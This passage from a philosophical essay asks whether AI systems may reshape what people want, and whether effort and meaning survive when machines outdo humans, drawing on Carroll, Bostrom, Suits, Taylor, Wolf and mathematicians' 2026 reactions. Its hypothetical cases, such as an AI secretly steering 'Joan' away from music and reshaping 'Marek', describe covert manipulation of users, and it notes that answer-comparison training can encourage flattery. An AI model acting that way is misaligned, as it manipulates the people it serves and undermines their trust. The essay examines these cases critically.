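| ParetoUD: do at least as well as no AI by every set of wants the person could have | Often allows only inaction | Neither |

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, resembles final reward and can encourage flattery.

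Initial reward seems an obvious way to protect Marek, and it is sometimes what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asks it for some. But if Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his wants, it would pull him back to those beliefs whenever he began to doubt them. Initial reward can also make people miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would help him become a poet and then keep him in a life he hated.

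ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. If the AI leaves Marek alone, his life scores 6 by his old wants and 6 by the wants the AI could give him. Spending every day in the workshop would lower the second score to 2, and spending every day on pastimes would lower the first to 4. Any division of his time other than half and half lowers one of the scores. The AI therefore may not help him spend more time in the workshop, even if he asks, because his life would then score lower by wants he has never had.

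Carroll and colleagues use these toy examples only to prove that each goal can fail, not to estimate how often it would. They also assume that the AI knows exactly what people want and how their wants would change. This strengthens their conclusion, because even with perfect knowledge the AI would still need someone to decide which wants count. Their model also can't directly represent a wish about how one's own wants should change, such as a wish that no AI should adjust them, and this limitation matters more for Marek.

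Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to build such wishes in. They think AI influence on what people want is natural and impossible to prevent, so they propose limits on how it happens. A system should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper values or make their factual beliefs less accurate, and the person should endorse the outcome at the end. The system should also limit how far and how fast it changes people relative to a baseline, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

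The endorsement condition would not protect Marek, because he would end up delighted with his pastimes. The accurate-beliefs condition would not protect him either if the AI never deceived him. The limit on the size of the change could protect him, since both his ratings moved by 6 points. But a strict limit would also stop an AI from helping someone in Vasanti's position to see abuse as a violation of her rights. Kanwal and Tran recognise this problem and accept that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention is inadequate when their present wants reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, but someone still has to decide which wants those are.

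*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) makes more of that decision in advance. It measures value by how much something adds to people's lasting ability to flourish. Ruan argues that the more a system can shape people's wants, the less their choices reveal about their welfare, so engagement should never be the only measure of success. Ruan also proposes "agency floors", minimum standards such as freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent and the ability to leave. No amount of other benefits can make up for falling below them, so Marek's 10 would not justify secretly changing him.

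Someone who thinks satisfaction is what matters will ask why the floors should take priority. Ruan's answer depends on counting agency as part of flourishing. Ruan leaves the exact standards to democratic and professional judgement, which is a much weaker safeguard if an AI has already shaped what voters want.

Protecting people's existing wants too firmly could also do harm. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns their values. At each step, the assistant moves a person's values, *V*, by α(*M* − *V*), where *M* is its picture of those values and α is the strength of its influence. Because *M* reflects the person's past values, an assistant with strong influence keeps the person close to those values while society changes. People keep trusting the assistant because it still agrees with them. Tomašev and colleagues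 call this value lock-in and favor assistants that adapt.

In Tomašev and colleagues' simulation, people do best when their values fit their social surroundings. Fit is a questionable measure of a good life, since Vasanti's early acceptance of abuse presumably fitted her surroundings quite well. The researchers say they are not making ethical recommendations, and that resisting one's society can be a moral necessity.

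### Parents, schools and other outside causes

Every want has outside causes. Joan may love music because a parent sang to her or a teacher lent her a violin. If an AI's influence makes her love of the archive less her own, a teacher's influence would seem to do the same to her love of music. Societies also shape wants on purpose. Kanwal and Tran mention Aristotle's view that moral education should train desires through habit, as well as schools that try to teach tolerance and health campaigns that try to make smoking less appealing. A wise AI might shape wants more carefully than most parents do.

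This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a want is authentic only if nobody else helped cause it. A critic of Joan's AI has to say what the AI did that good parents and teachers don't do. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI training, arguing that systems should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences but may ignore illegitimate ones. It adds that designers would have to understand what caused each change.

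One possible difference is that schools publish what they teach, whereas Joan's AI hid what it was doing. But small children have little idea how their parents are shaping them, and few people object when parents praise kindness. Openness matters more between adults, because an adult who knows about the influence can refuse it. If the AI had explained its plan to Marek and he had agreed, it would have been more like a teacher he had hired.

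Reversibility is less useful than it sounds. Learning to read is practically irreversible, yet people rarely object to it. Marek's change might be fully reversible, but he would never ask to reverse it, since that would mean exchanging a 10 for an 8. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that updating an AI's picture of its users may not help if the AI has already locked in their wants, because they may ask to stay as they are. Scheduling Marek's reversal in advance would help more. He could try the new tastes for a month, get the old ones back automatically, and then decide with some memory of both.

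We can tell a parent from a tobacco company by asking whose interest the influence serves, but that doesn't help us tell a parent from Joan's AI, which was trying to benefit her. Nor does it settle Marek's case, because people who disagree about whose wants count will disagree about what is in his interest. The question is still worth asking about a company that profits from the wants it creates, especially since experiments have found that chatbots can shift people's opinions.

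A more promising test is whether the AI widens or narrows the range of things a person can enjoy. A good teacher usually widens it. Suppose the AI had taught Marek to rate the pastimes at 10 but left his rating for making things at 8. Supporting the workshop would then score 8 by both his old and his new wants, and he would have two good ways to spend a day. Instead, the AI cut his love of making things from 8 to 2, and all he gained was that he wouldn't miss the workshop. Taylor's Sisyphus, with his implanted love of rolling a stone, is an extreme case of the same narrowing. Parents sometimes narrow wants too, as when they teach a child not to enjoy hitting people, but they can point to a reason besides making the child easier to please.

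Parents also differ from an AI because a young child has few settled wants to override, and parents can't avoid influencing the child. Marek had a settled want, and the AI could have left it alone. Parents also compete with friends, teachers, books and other families, so children who dislike what they learn at home can usually find something else. An AI that chose most of what a person saw and heard might have no such competition. This difference is only one of degree, but it could be very large.

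People who think the AI wronged Joan still have to say what it should do now. To make her want to compose again, it would have to change her wants, even though she loves her archive and sees no reason to give it up. It could instead tell her what it did, stop steering her away from music, and let her decide whether to go to a concert.

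## Is effort worth anything when a machine does everything better?

If Joan went to the concert and took up composing again, she might wonder why she should spend two years on a string quartet when the AI could write a better one in a few seconds, and would do so for anyone who asked.

### From no jobs to no need for effort

In his book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom extends this problem to almost everything people do. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom begins with a stage he calls shallow redundancy, in which machines do virtually all paid work. People would still have practical reasons to exert themselves, since they would have to exercise to stay fit and study to learn a language. Bostrom thinks they could live well if society taught them to use their leisure, for instance by encouraging hobbies, sport, conversation and a love of nature. He describes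 historical precedents for such a culture.

Deep redundancy takes away the practical reasons for effort too, because a machine could deliver any result a person might work for, and do it sooner and better. Bostrom imagines tiny robots that condition people's muscles while they sleep, and an AI that edits their brains to add knowledge and skills without study.

Someone who runs every morning may do it to stay fit, because she enjoys it, or because she likes being someone who sticks to a hard plan. If machines could keep her fit, she would lose only the first reason. Other activities depend much more on their results. For example, hardly anyone would study for an anatomy exam if they could wake up knowing anatomy.

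Hammerton expects many readers to wonder why they should care about such a distant problem now. Bostrom answers that extreme cases help people work out what they value, much as a particle accelerator helps physicists find out what matter is made of. People who would still go running once robots had made it useless must have some reason besides fitness.

Speaking to Whitworth in December 2025 in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Stuart Russell asked why anyone would get out of bed or go to school if a safe superintelligence had cured diseases and ended drudgery. He doesn't think such a life is impossible, but he keeps asking people to describe how it might work, and says "No one is able to do it."

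That is weak evidence that nobody could live such a life, because people are generally bad at describing ways of life they haven't seen. Many retired people get up happily without a job. School is a harder case. Adults can now tell a bored child that she will need to read, but under deep redundancy this would be false. They would have to persuade her that reading is worth the trouble anyway, and some children would never read enough to find out that it is.

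The writer Scott Alexander makes a similar complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Bostrom's book includes several short stories, but apparently none is set in a deep utopia. Alexander isn't sure he could write such a story himself with characters whose lives readers would find happy and meaningful.

### Achievement and games

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford gives a reason to value effort even when nobody needs the result. She argues that an achievement is a difficult process through which a person competently causes some product. Difficulty depends on how much effort the task takes, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement for a small child but not for most adults. Competence requires some understanding of what one is doing, which rules out lucky guesses. Bradford thinks difficult activity is good in itself, partly because it exercises the will, which she considers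 as characteristic of human beings as reason.

Suppose Joan writes her quartet while an AI on her phone could finish it at any moment. If she never asks for its help, the quartet is as hard to write as it would have been without the AI, and she produces it just as competently, so her achievement is intact by Bradford's definition. She would achieve less if she asked the AI to repair the slow movement, or if it secretly steered her toward the right chords, though in the second case she wouldn't know it.

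Bradford's theory has trouble with pointless difficulty. Joan could make the quartet harder to write by working in the dark, but few people would think that made it more worth doing. Bradford can reply that the product's value counts as well as the effort's. Under deep redundancy, though, the world would have better quartets whether or not Joan wrote hers, so it is doubtful how much hers adds. Her exertion would still have value, but Bradford's theory doesn't settle how much of a worthwhile life could consist of it.

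*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) discusses two terms other philosophers have used for these losses. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm wrote of "achievement gaps", which open when people no longer play a crucial part in producing something valuable. Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther added "striving gaps", which affect the process as well as the result. Joan could avoid a striving gap by refusing help, but the achievement gap would remain because the world still wouldn't need her quartet.

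Bernard Suits gave a bolder answer in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole, a goal anyone could describe without mentioning golf. The rules forbid the easy way of getting it there, carrying it, and the golfer accepts them because they make golf possible.

Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything people want as soon as they think of it, and scientists have already discovered everything. He concluded that playing games would be the only thing left worth doing. One character, John Striver, grows bored and builds a house by hand. Another, William Seeker, works on a scientific problem without looking up the answer. Suits thought both men were playing games and saw nothing wrong with that.

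On this view, having help one request away doesn't make effort less worthwhile, because every game rules out some easier method. Alexander reports that Bostrom makes the same point about climbers, who consider it cheating to go up Everest by helicopter.

Suits's answer works better for golf than for Joan's composing. A golfer has no use for a ball in a hole except as part of the game. Joan may want a beautiful new quartet to exist. If so, refusing help makes no sense, because the AI would give her a more beautiful one. She can still compose as a game, but that changes her reason for composing. Suits saw this difficulty. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people like Striver and Seeker decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that old scientific problems need solving again, and eventually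 they outlaw the computers.

Danaher accepts a life of games more cheerfully. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is bad for most people and that they could flourish in a world of low-stakes games, where they would develop skills and virtues for their own sake. In an earlier paper, which Scripter quotes, he pointed out that people already find excellence, social contribution, community and status in hobbies and voluntary work, and would find more if their jobs didn't take up so much time.

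This is a convincing reply to shallow redundancy. Three of Danaher's four goods would probably survive deep redundancy as well. An amateur choir can be excellent by human standards, its members can be friends, and they can admire the best soprano. Social contribution is the exception, because volunteers would contribute little by running a food bank that an AI could run better, unless people specifically wanted human company.

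Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. He imagines a world where scientists fully understand genetics and training, so a computer can predict exactly how much each person will be able to lift in two years. The strongest competitors would differ only in how faithfully they followed the program, and one might lose because he missed a session to attend his mother's funeral. If people could also buy better bodies, the contest would mostly be about which bodies the rules allowed.

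Chess suggests that people tolerate a good deal of predictability. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.91. Players still enter tournaments against much stronger opponents, but they don't know beforehand which games the stronger player will fail to win, whereas Alexander's weightlifters would know every result in advance.

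Some challenges also need a real chance of disaster. A climber who can summon a rescue at any moment faces less danger than Edmund Hillary did, however firmly she intends not to call. Alexander particularly liked Bostrom's passing suggestion of "utopia-free zones", where no help is available and a climber who fell into a crevasse could die.

Utopia-free zones would also answer Yudkowsky's complaint that an easy way out makes a challenge feel less real, because there would be no way out of them. But a climber dying in a crevasse might beg for rescue, and someone would have to decide beforehand whether her choice to enter the zone should bind her. Enforcing such choices would mean letting people die for the sake of a more authentic climb, but without enforcement there would be no utopia-free zones.

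### Living beside greater minds

The society in Banks's Culture novels is close to deep redundancy. Its people live for about four hundred years among games, parties and love affairs. In his essay on the Culture, Yudkowsky objects both to the Minds' presence and to how the people spend their days. Their games are complicated but have no lasting effect on the rest of their lives. When they want something, they ask a Mind for it and never have to work out how to get it. They also don't seem to become cleverer or stronger over the centuries.

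The Culture justifies its easy life by helping less fortunate civilizations, and some of its citizens join in. Yudkowsky thinks this can't give them a lasting purpose, because the Minds could do the job faster and would eventually run out of people to rescue. He argues that the humans need someone to need them, but the Minds don't. If people had to live near greater minds, he would give them emotions that let them do so happily. He would also let people grow more intelligent until they became something like Minds themselves.

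One reader objected that the Minds are hardly better off, since they too have nothing important left to do and seem to pass the time by driving ships and tinkering with other civilizations. If so, becoming a Mind would free Joan from being second best but would not give her anything that needed doing.

A more common reply is that most people already live with being outdone. Nearly every amateur cellist has heard recordings of much better players. Alexander also says that most people today don't transform societies or make unique contributions, and that they could live equally ordinary lives in a deep utopia.

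This is a good answer to wounded pride, but it overlooks scarcity. Suppose fifteen people in a town need operations this week and the best surgeon can do only ten. The other five need the second-best surgeon. If the best surgeon could operate on any number of people at once, nobody would need the second-best. People can usually be useful without being the best because the best can't do all the work. An AI that could run as many copies of itself as anyone wanted would not have that limit.

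The reply is much stronger for activities that were never useful in this way. In Banks's novel *Look to Windward*, the composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write music like his, and learns that it could. The Mind compares him to a climber who struggles for days up a mountain and finds a party picnicking at the top, having arrived by aircraft. It adds that good manners require them to share the picnic and admire the climb. Ziller goes on composing, but his fame and large audience make this easier for him than it would be for Joan.

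### Evidence about effort, work and idleness

Psychologists have found that people both avoid effort and value it, which Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola (2018) call the effort paradox. People usually take the easier of two routes to the same reward, yet they often value things more for having worked for them, and some choose strenuous hobbies such as mountain climbing.

Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely (2012) asked some people to assemble a plain IKEA storage box and gave others the same box ready-made. The builders offered an average of 78 cents to keep theirs, while the others offered 48 cents. The boxes were alike, so better workmanship can't explain the difference. But in a related experiment the effect disappeared when people failed to finish or had to take apart what they had made. People seem to want their effort to produce something, even something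 as ordinary as a storage box.

Christopher Hsee and colleagues (2010) tested whether people prefer being busy or idle. Students had fifteen minutes to fill between two questionnaires. They could hand in the first one nearby and wait, or walk to a more distant spot and back, and they got a chocolate either way. When both places offered the same kind, 32% chose to walk, compared with 59% when the kinds were different but equally popular. The students who walked reported feeling better afterward than those who waited, and in another experiment so did people who had no choice about being busy.

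These students apparently needed an excuse to do what would make them happier, and a trivial one was enough. That is encouraging for artificial purpose, Bostrom's idea of giving people invented goals. But the experiment lasted only fifteen minutes, and a reason good enough for a walk across campus may not keep someone motivated for forty years.

Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) combined 237 studies that compared employed and unemployed people at one point in time and 87 that followed people over time. On average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people with jobs. Distress rose when people lost jobs and fell when they found new ones, which suggests that unemployment caused much of it.

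But losing a job usually means losing money and status as well as things to do, and an AI-run society could replace the money. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of income from that of work in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They gave some refugees paid work, gave others the same amount of money without work, and compared both with a control group. Work improved psychological well-being far more than money alone. When offered the chance to continue for a time without pay, 66% of the workers were willing. The refugees had little else to do, though, so the result may apply more to enforced idleness than to a society with clubs, schools and gardens.

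A German study by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) suggests that unemployment hurts partly because of lost status. Long-term unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although they had no job before or after. People who retired from jobs showed no comparable gain. The most likely explanation is that the unemployed stopped feeling that they were failing to meet others' expectations. If nobody had a job, nobody would feel this way, and some of the misery of unemployment would disappear.

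Lottery winners have the opposite combination, plenty of money and no disgrace. Philip Brickman and colleagues (1978) found that 22 winners were not significantly happier than their neighbors and took less pleasure in everyday things. A far larger Swedish study by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) compared players 5 to 22 years after they had won different amounts. Large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for over a decade and had smaller effects on happiness and mental health.

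The Swedish result is good evidence against the idea that unearned comfort makes people miserable. It is weaker evidence about life without work, because most winners chose to keep jobs where someone still needed them, even though they no longer had to work as much. Research on Swedish lotteries also found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize.

Experiments with AI assistance come closer to showing what happens when a machine does the interesting part of a task. Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 participants, who did short tasks such as writing an email or thinking of ideas. Some had help from an AI chatbot on one task and then did a different task alone. The help improved their work on the first task but not on the second. When they switched to working alone, their motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20% on average,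 though they also felt more in control.

We would expect motivation to drop if having help makes unaided work feel tedious. But these were small tasks for strangers on the internet, and few people care about a practice email as much as Joan cared about music. A better test would follow people who had devoted years to something before a machine became better at it.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians have recently become such people. In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous open problems one after another. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that a language model can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude for about six weeks to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had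 been open for 167 years. A computer checked all of the proof's roughly 17 million lines of code before any human understood it. At about the same time, an Italian mathematician who had spent nearly twelve years on the problem rushed out an unfinished manuscript.

In September 2026, before that proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a joint statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify those ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that an AI can now supply the solution without people ever coming to understand the ideas behind it. They also point out that teachers often choose problems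 mainly to develop their students' skills.

If the medallists are right, mathematicians have less to lose than it seems, because they would still have to work to understand a theorem that a machine had proved. Only the brain editing Bostrom describes would make that work unnecessary too.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) illustrates this with a memory of trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about eleven. He started with cubes, unaware that Leonhard Euler had dealt with that case more than two hundred years earlier. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6 each time. He discovered that taking differences of *n*th powers *n* times always gives the constant *n*!, or 1 × 2 × … × *n*. He never got near a proof, but he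 later understood polynomials much better than he would have otherwise.

Gowers learned just as much even though Euler had done it first. But Gowers didn't know about Euler, and he hoped to prove the whole theorem. A child today could find a complete proof in seconds, and would have to want to do the exercise for its own sake.

Gowers still refused to sign the statement, because he thinks it describes only some mathematicians. Many want understanding above all and solve problems to get it. Others, including him, mainly want to solve problems and seek understanding because it helps them do so. Machines have taken over the part of the work that this second group values most. Gowers has felt this in his own research. His group tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, but language models can now manage without those insights, so the group has lost one of its main motivations.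 He still finds the work interesting and valuable. Since he doesn't need to worry about his job or reputation, what he has lost seems to be mainly a sense of purpose.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replies to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that understanding is the real value of mathematics but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and groups of mathematicians could learn to interpret an AI's proofs in the same way. That would give them plenty of work, though they might not enjoy interpreting a machine's discoveries as much as making their own.

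Young mathematicians face a loss of prospects as well. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions about AI, and published the results in October 2026. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70% thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since mid-July, while 9% thought they had become more likely to stay. Seventy-seven percent felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated. Eighty-six respondents said they would be "very unhappy" if an AI solved a problem they were working on, and 6 said they would be "very happy".

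Much of this could be fear for their careers. In the same survey, 76% expected it to become harder to get a permanent post. A student whose problem is solved by an AI may lose a publication she needs for a job, so her unhappiness doesn't show that she has lost her sense of purpose. DeepTech also reports that more than half of those who use AI for research dislike it, yet over 60% of users pay for it themselves, largely for fear of falling behind, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on it. People who did mathematics only because they loved it would have little reason to pay for a tool they disliked.

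The survey probably also overstates how gloomy students are. It began as a questionnaire for a letter to one department about the problems AI was causing, then spread to other universities, so worried students may have been more likely to answer. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes interviews in the summer of 2026 with more than 20 mathematicians, from new graduate students to prominent professors. Many were optimistic about their own work in the near future, but AI has solved many more mathematical problems since then.

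Etingof and Gerovitch propose reforms that would ease the career problem. They want to end what they call an "ownership culture", in which mathematicians earn jobs by being first to prove things. Departments would judge candidates more by talks, discussion, oral examinations and teaching. A student could then get credit for thoroughly understanding an AI's proof, though she might still be sad that she hadn't found it herself.

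In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) goes further and argues that mathematics is by definition a human practice. If producing truths were all that mattered, he says, society should divide its resources among people, computers and planks of wood according to how many truths each can produce. But a definition can't show that the practice is worth paying for, and taxpayers who mainly want the results might be happy to fund the computers.

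Supporters of Danaher would tell a disappointed mathematician that there are many other good things to do. Scripter thinks this overlooks how people's lives give their activities meaning. Someone who has spent fifteen years becoming a number theorist has friends, habits and ambitions that all depend on number theory. She can take up gardening, which may be just as worthwhile, but it can't replace what those years prepared her for. Scripter's argument is strongest for people who live through the change. A child who grew up after it would never have formed those ambitions, and might not understand the disappointment.

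### Why chess kept its players

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. A phone can now beat any human player, yet people still play. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, though many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and a popular television series brought in a lot of new players.

Chess fits Suits's definition almost perfectly. A checkmate has no use outside the game, so computers could not make human players less useful. The rules forbid players to consult a computer during a game, and tournaments and websites try hard to catch those who do. Spectators want to see what people can do under pressure, and most amateurs already knew that thousands of people could beat them.

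The strongest players had more to lose. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost a match to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He said that even if he became the best player again, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". For him, part of the point had been to be better than anyone or anything else.

Computers have also changed how people play chess at the top level. Professionals memorize long openings that they have prepared with a computer, and some find this dull. When a game becomes too easy or too familiar, players can change its rules. Chess960, for example, places the pieces behind the pawns in one of 960 starting arrangements, so that players have to think for themselves from the first move.

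Mathematicians can't change which theorems are true, but they also have a game of this kind. Every year, teenagers at the International Mathematical Olympiad spend nine hours over two days on six problems that the organizers have already solved. The contest would be just as hard if an AI could solve every problem in a second. A research mathematician who turned to such contests would still have the difficulty, the company and the rivalry, but she would give up the hope of discovering something nobody knew.

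## Can an AI give people a purpose that counts?

A mathematician who had lost hope of discovering anything might ask an AI for something else to live for. The AI could change her so that she longed for an activity it could always provide, or it could find or invent a task for her. If meaning requires only that a person wants badly enough to do what she is doing, either method would work.

### Two verdicts on Sisyphus

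The American philosopher Richard Taylor used the same story to give opposite answers to this question, nearly thirty years apart. In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and it always rolls back down. In a 1970 book chapter, Taylor treated this as a perfect picture of a meaningless life. He argued that it is meaningless because nothing ever comes of the work, not because the work is hard, since rolling a pebble would be just as pointless.

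Taylor then imagined that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him crave rolling stones. As soon as he gets one to the top, he is eager to start another. Taylor first concluded that this adds "not the least shred of meaningfulness", because the stones still roll back, but he had changed his mind by the end of the chapter.

Taylor had noticed that hardly any life would pass the test Sisyphus fails. Glow-worms in New Zealand caves spend months trapping insects, only to become adults that live for a day or two, lay eggs and die. People build farmhouses that fall into ruin while their children build others. Taylor also imagined the stones staying put and becoming a beautiful temple. Once Sisyphus had finished it, he would have nothing to do but look at it for eternity, which Taylor called "infinite boredom". He concluded that what counts is having the will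 to do what one is doing. He thought migrating birds would gain nothing from a cage full of food, because flying is what matters to them.

On this view, an AI that could implant a craving could easily give people meaning. But Taylor's argument from boredom supports the view less than it seems to. Gods who can implant a craving for stones could just as easily implant a delight in looking at temples, and then Sisyphus would never be bored. The comparison suggests that a bored person is badly off whatever he has built, but it doesn't show that a craving is enough for meaning.

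In *The Meaning of Life (III)*, a 1999 magazine essay, Taylor reversed his verdict. He wrote that if Sisyphus enjoys his work because of a drug, Sisyphus has merely been "rendered content with a meaningless existence". Taylor then improved Sisyphus's situation one step at a time to find out what was missing.

If every stone stays at the top, Sisyphus only produces a growing heap of rubble, which is no better. If other people use the stones to build a temple as grand as the Taj Mahal without his knowledge, his work has a worthwhile result, but his life has no more meaning than that of an ox hauling the same load. If he sees the temple being built and understands his part in it, he is better off, but he is still a slave carrying out someone else's plan. Taylor calls his life meaningful only when he designs the temple himself and places the stones according to his design.

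The steps add a worthwhile result, then knowledge of it, then authorship. Authorship alone isn't enough. Taylor also mentions a man who made a tremendous ball of string, which was presumably his own idea but wasn't a worthwhile result. An AI could direct people toward a splendid result and show them the plans, but they would then be like the slave who can see the temple. If it secretly led Sisyphus to think of each part of the design, he would feel like the architect but still be carrying out someone else's plan.

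Taylor drew the harsh conclusion that only creative lives are meaningful and that relatively few people can lead one. Most people, he wrote, repeat the same day until they die and leave nothing of worth except children who do the same. That is hard to believe of a good nurse or a devoted father. The steps in his argument are more convincing than the conclusion, since a nurse can also understand her work, decide how to do it and achieve something worthwhile.

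### Loving what is worth loving

Nurses and fathers fit more easily into the hybrid view that Wolf (2010) defends in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*. She thinks meaning arises when a person loves something that is worth loving and can "do something about it or with it". Her examples include visiting her brother in hospital, helping a friend move a sofa, and staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume. She does these things out of love, as a cellist or a gardener may act out of love for music or flowers. She isn't seeking her own benefit, since an hour in a drab room with an irritable brother does her little good, and she doesn't think duty requires her to make the costume's wings stand out at a good angle.

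The drugged Sisyphus loves a task that isn't worth loving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Wolf's view also denies meaning to people who don't care about their worthwhile projects. That seems too strict for someone who does a great deal of good through charity work that bores her. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds instead that her life has some meaning and would have more if she cared about the work.

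Wolf's view also requires someone to judge which activities are worth loving, and critics think this invites elitism. In a comment printed in Wolf's book, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt warns that philosophers might wrongly exclude pursuits that deeply absorb people, such as breeding horses. He and the philosopher Nomy Arpaly think there is no need to require that an activity be worth loving, because no normal adult would find fulfillment in gazing at a goldfish. Wolf thinks it is good if her view makes people ask whether horse breeding or analytic philosophy deserves so much attention.

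Haidt and Arpaly's reply works fairly well now, because human nature rules out most of the absurd cases. It would fail in the future Bostrom describes, where human nature becomes "fully malleable". An AI could then make someone as absorbed in a goldfish as Wolf is in philosophy. Anyone who thought this person was missing something would need a standard other than absorption. The charge of elitism would also become more serious if one AI, rather than a few philosophers, decided what was worth loving.

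### When nobody needs the result

Metz starts from the clearest cases of meaning. In his inaugural lecture, published in the Mail & Guardian (2010), he looked for a theory of the great meaning that comes from "the good, the true and the beautiful", and gave Nelson Mandela's part in overcoming apartheid as an example. Hammerton explains that, on Metz's theory, a person's orientation toward the good must produce value in the world. Deep redundancy, in which nothing requires human effort, seems to make that impossible.

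Many people share the concern behind this requirement. Dietz (2023), in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, quotes Suits's character Skepticus, who says people like to build houses or do research "to some purpose, you know, not just for the hell of it".

A person can produce something valuable even if someone else would otherwise have produced it. If Joan sits with a frightened neighbor, she comforts him, even if a machine would have come had she stayed home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar reply to the argument that nothing anyone does can matter because the universe already contains infinite value, which no one can increase. The reply is that people may get meaning from being the source of some value, even if the total is no greater.

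This reply is less comforting if the machine would do the job better. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* points out that if a robot nanny were ideal, parents who looked after their own children would always be doing them some harm. A person who wanted to be a source of good would then have to choose between doing good herself and letting others have something better. She could avoid the choice only if her own involvement was part of what made the result good.

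### Creating a purpose

In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview with Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom says that necessary tasks hold people's lives together as an exoskeleton holds together an insect's soft parts. If an AI met every practical need, people's lives could lose that structure. One of his remedies is artificial purpose, and its simplest form is a game such as golf. As in Suits's account of games, the goal has to include limits on how the player may achieve it, or she would just ask the AI for the result.

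Other people can make a goal harder to drop than a hobby like golf, which a player can give up whenever she likes. A Goodreads reviewer of *Deep Utopia* gives the example of a friend who arranges to fall into a pool of lava unless you prove a theorem by a deadline without help from an AI. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a milder version, in which a friend pledges to be sad unless you climb Everest, and if necessary has his brain altered to make sure he would be. Climbing it would then save your friend from real sadness, and he does some good by giving you a purpose.

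Alexander finds this a little gimmicky. The friend's sadness exists only so that you can relieve it. In his 1970 chapter, Taylor imagined two people carrying a gem back and forth in a relay that nobody can win. Two friends who took turns rescuing each other from pledged sadness would be doing much the same. The arrangement is also cruel, because if you broke an ankle on the mountain, your friend would suffer for nothing. His pledge gives you a strong reason to climb Everest, but it also gives you a reason to ask him not to make another.

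Bostrom has better examples that don't threaten anyone. Suppose you want to give your friend what she wants, and she wants you to do a certain thing yourself. An AI could produce almost any other result for her, but she gets this one only if you do it. Bostrom admits that this example is "a bit hokey" but thinks subtler versions are common. Greenberg suggests a wedding speech. The couple might be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote yours, however good it was. Wolf's butterfly costume could be another example. A machine could sew better wings, but her daughter may want the ones her mother made.

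Traditions can also require personal effort. Bostrom argues that a community would not have kept up its tradition if robots performed its rituals. Alexander adds that no robot can fast on Yom Kippur for you, and that if your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it. He also wonders whether religious ritual would survive if a superintelligence could establish which religion was true, and suspects that going to church would then feel like doing one's taxes.

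In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bi (2025) asks about a robot that is better than a human parent in every way. Bostrom answers that replacing the parent would still end a relationship that people value for its own sake, even if nobody noticed the change. This partly answers the problem of the ideal nanny, because a child whose parents handed everything over would get better care but lose that relationship.

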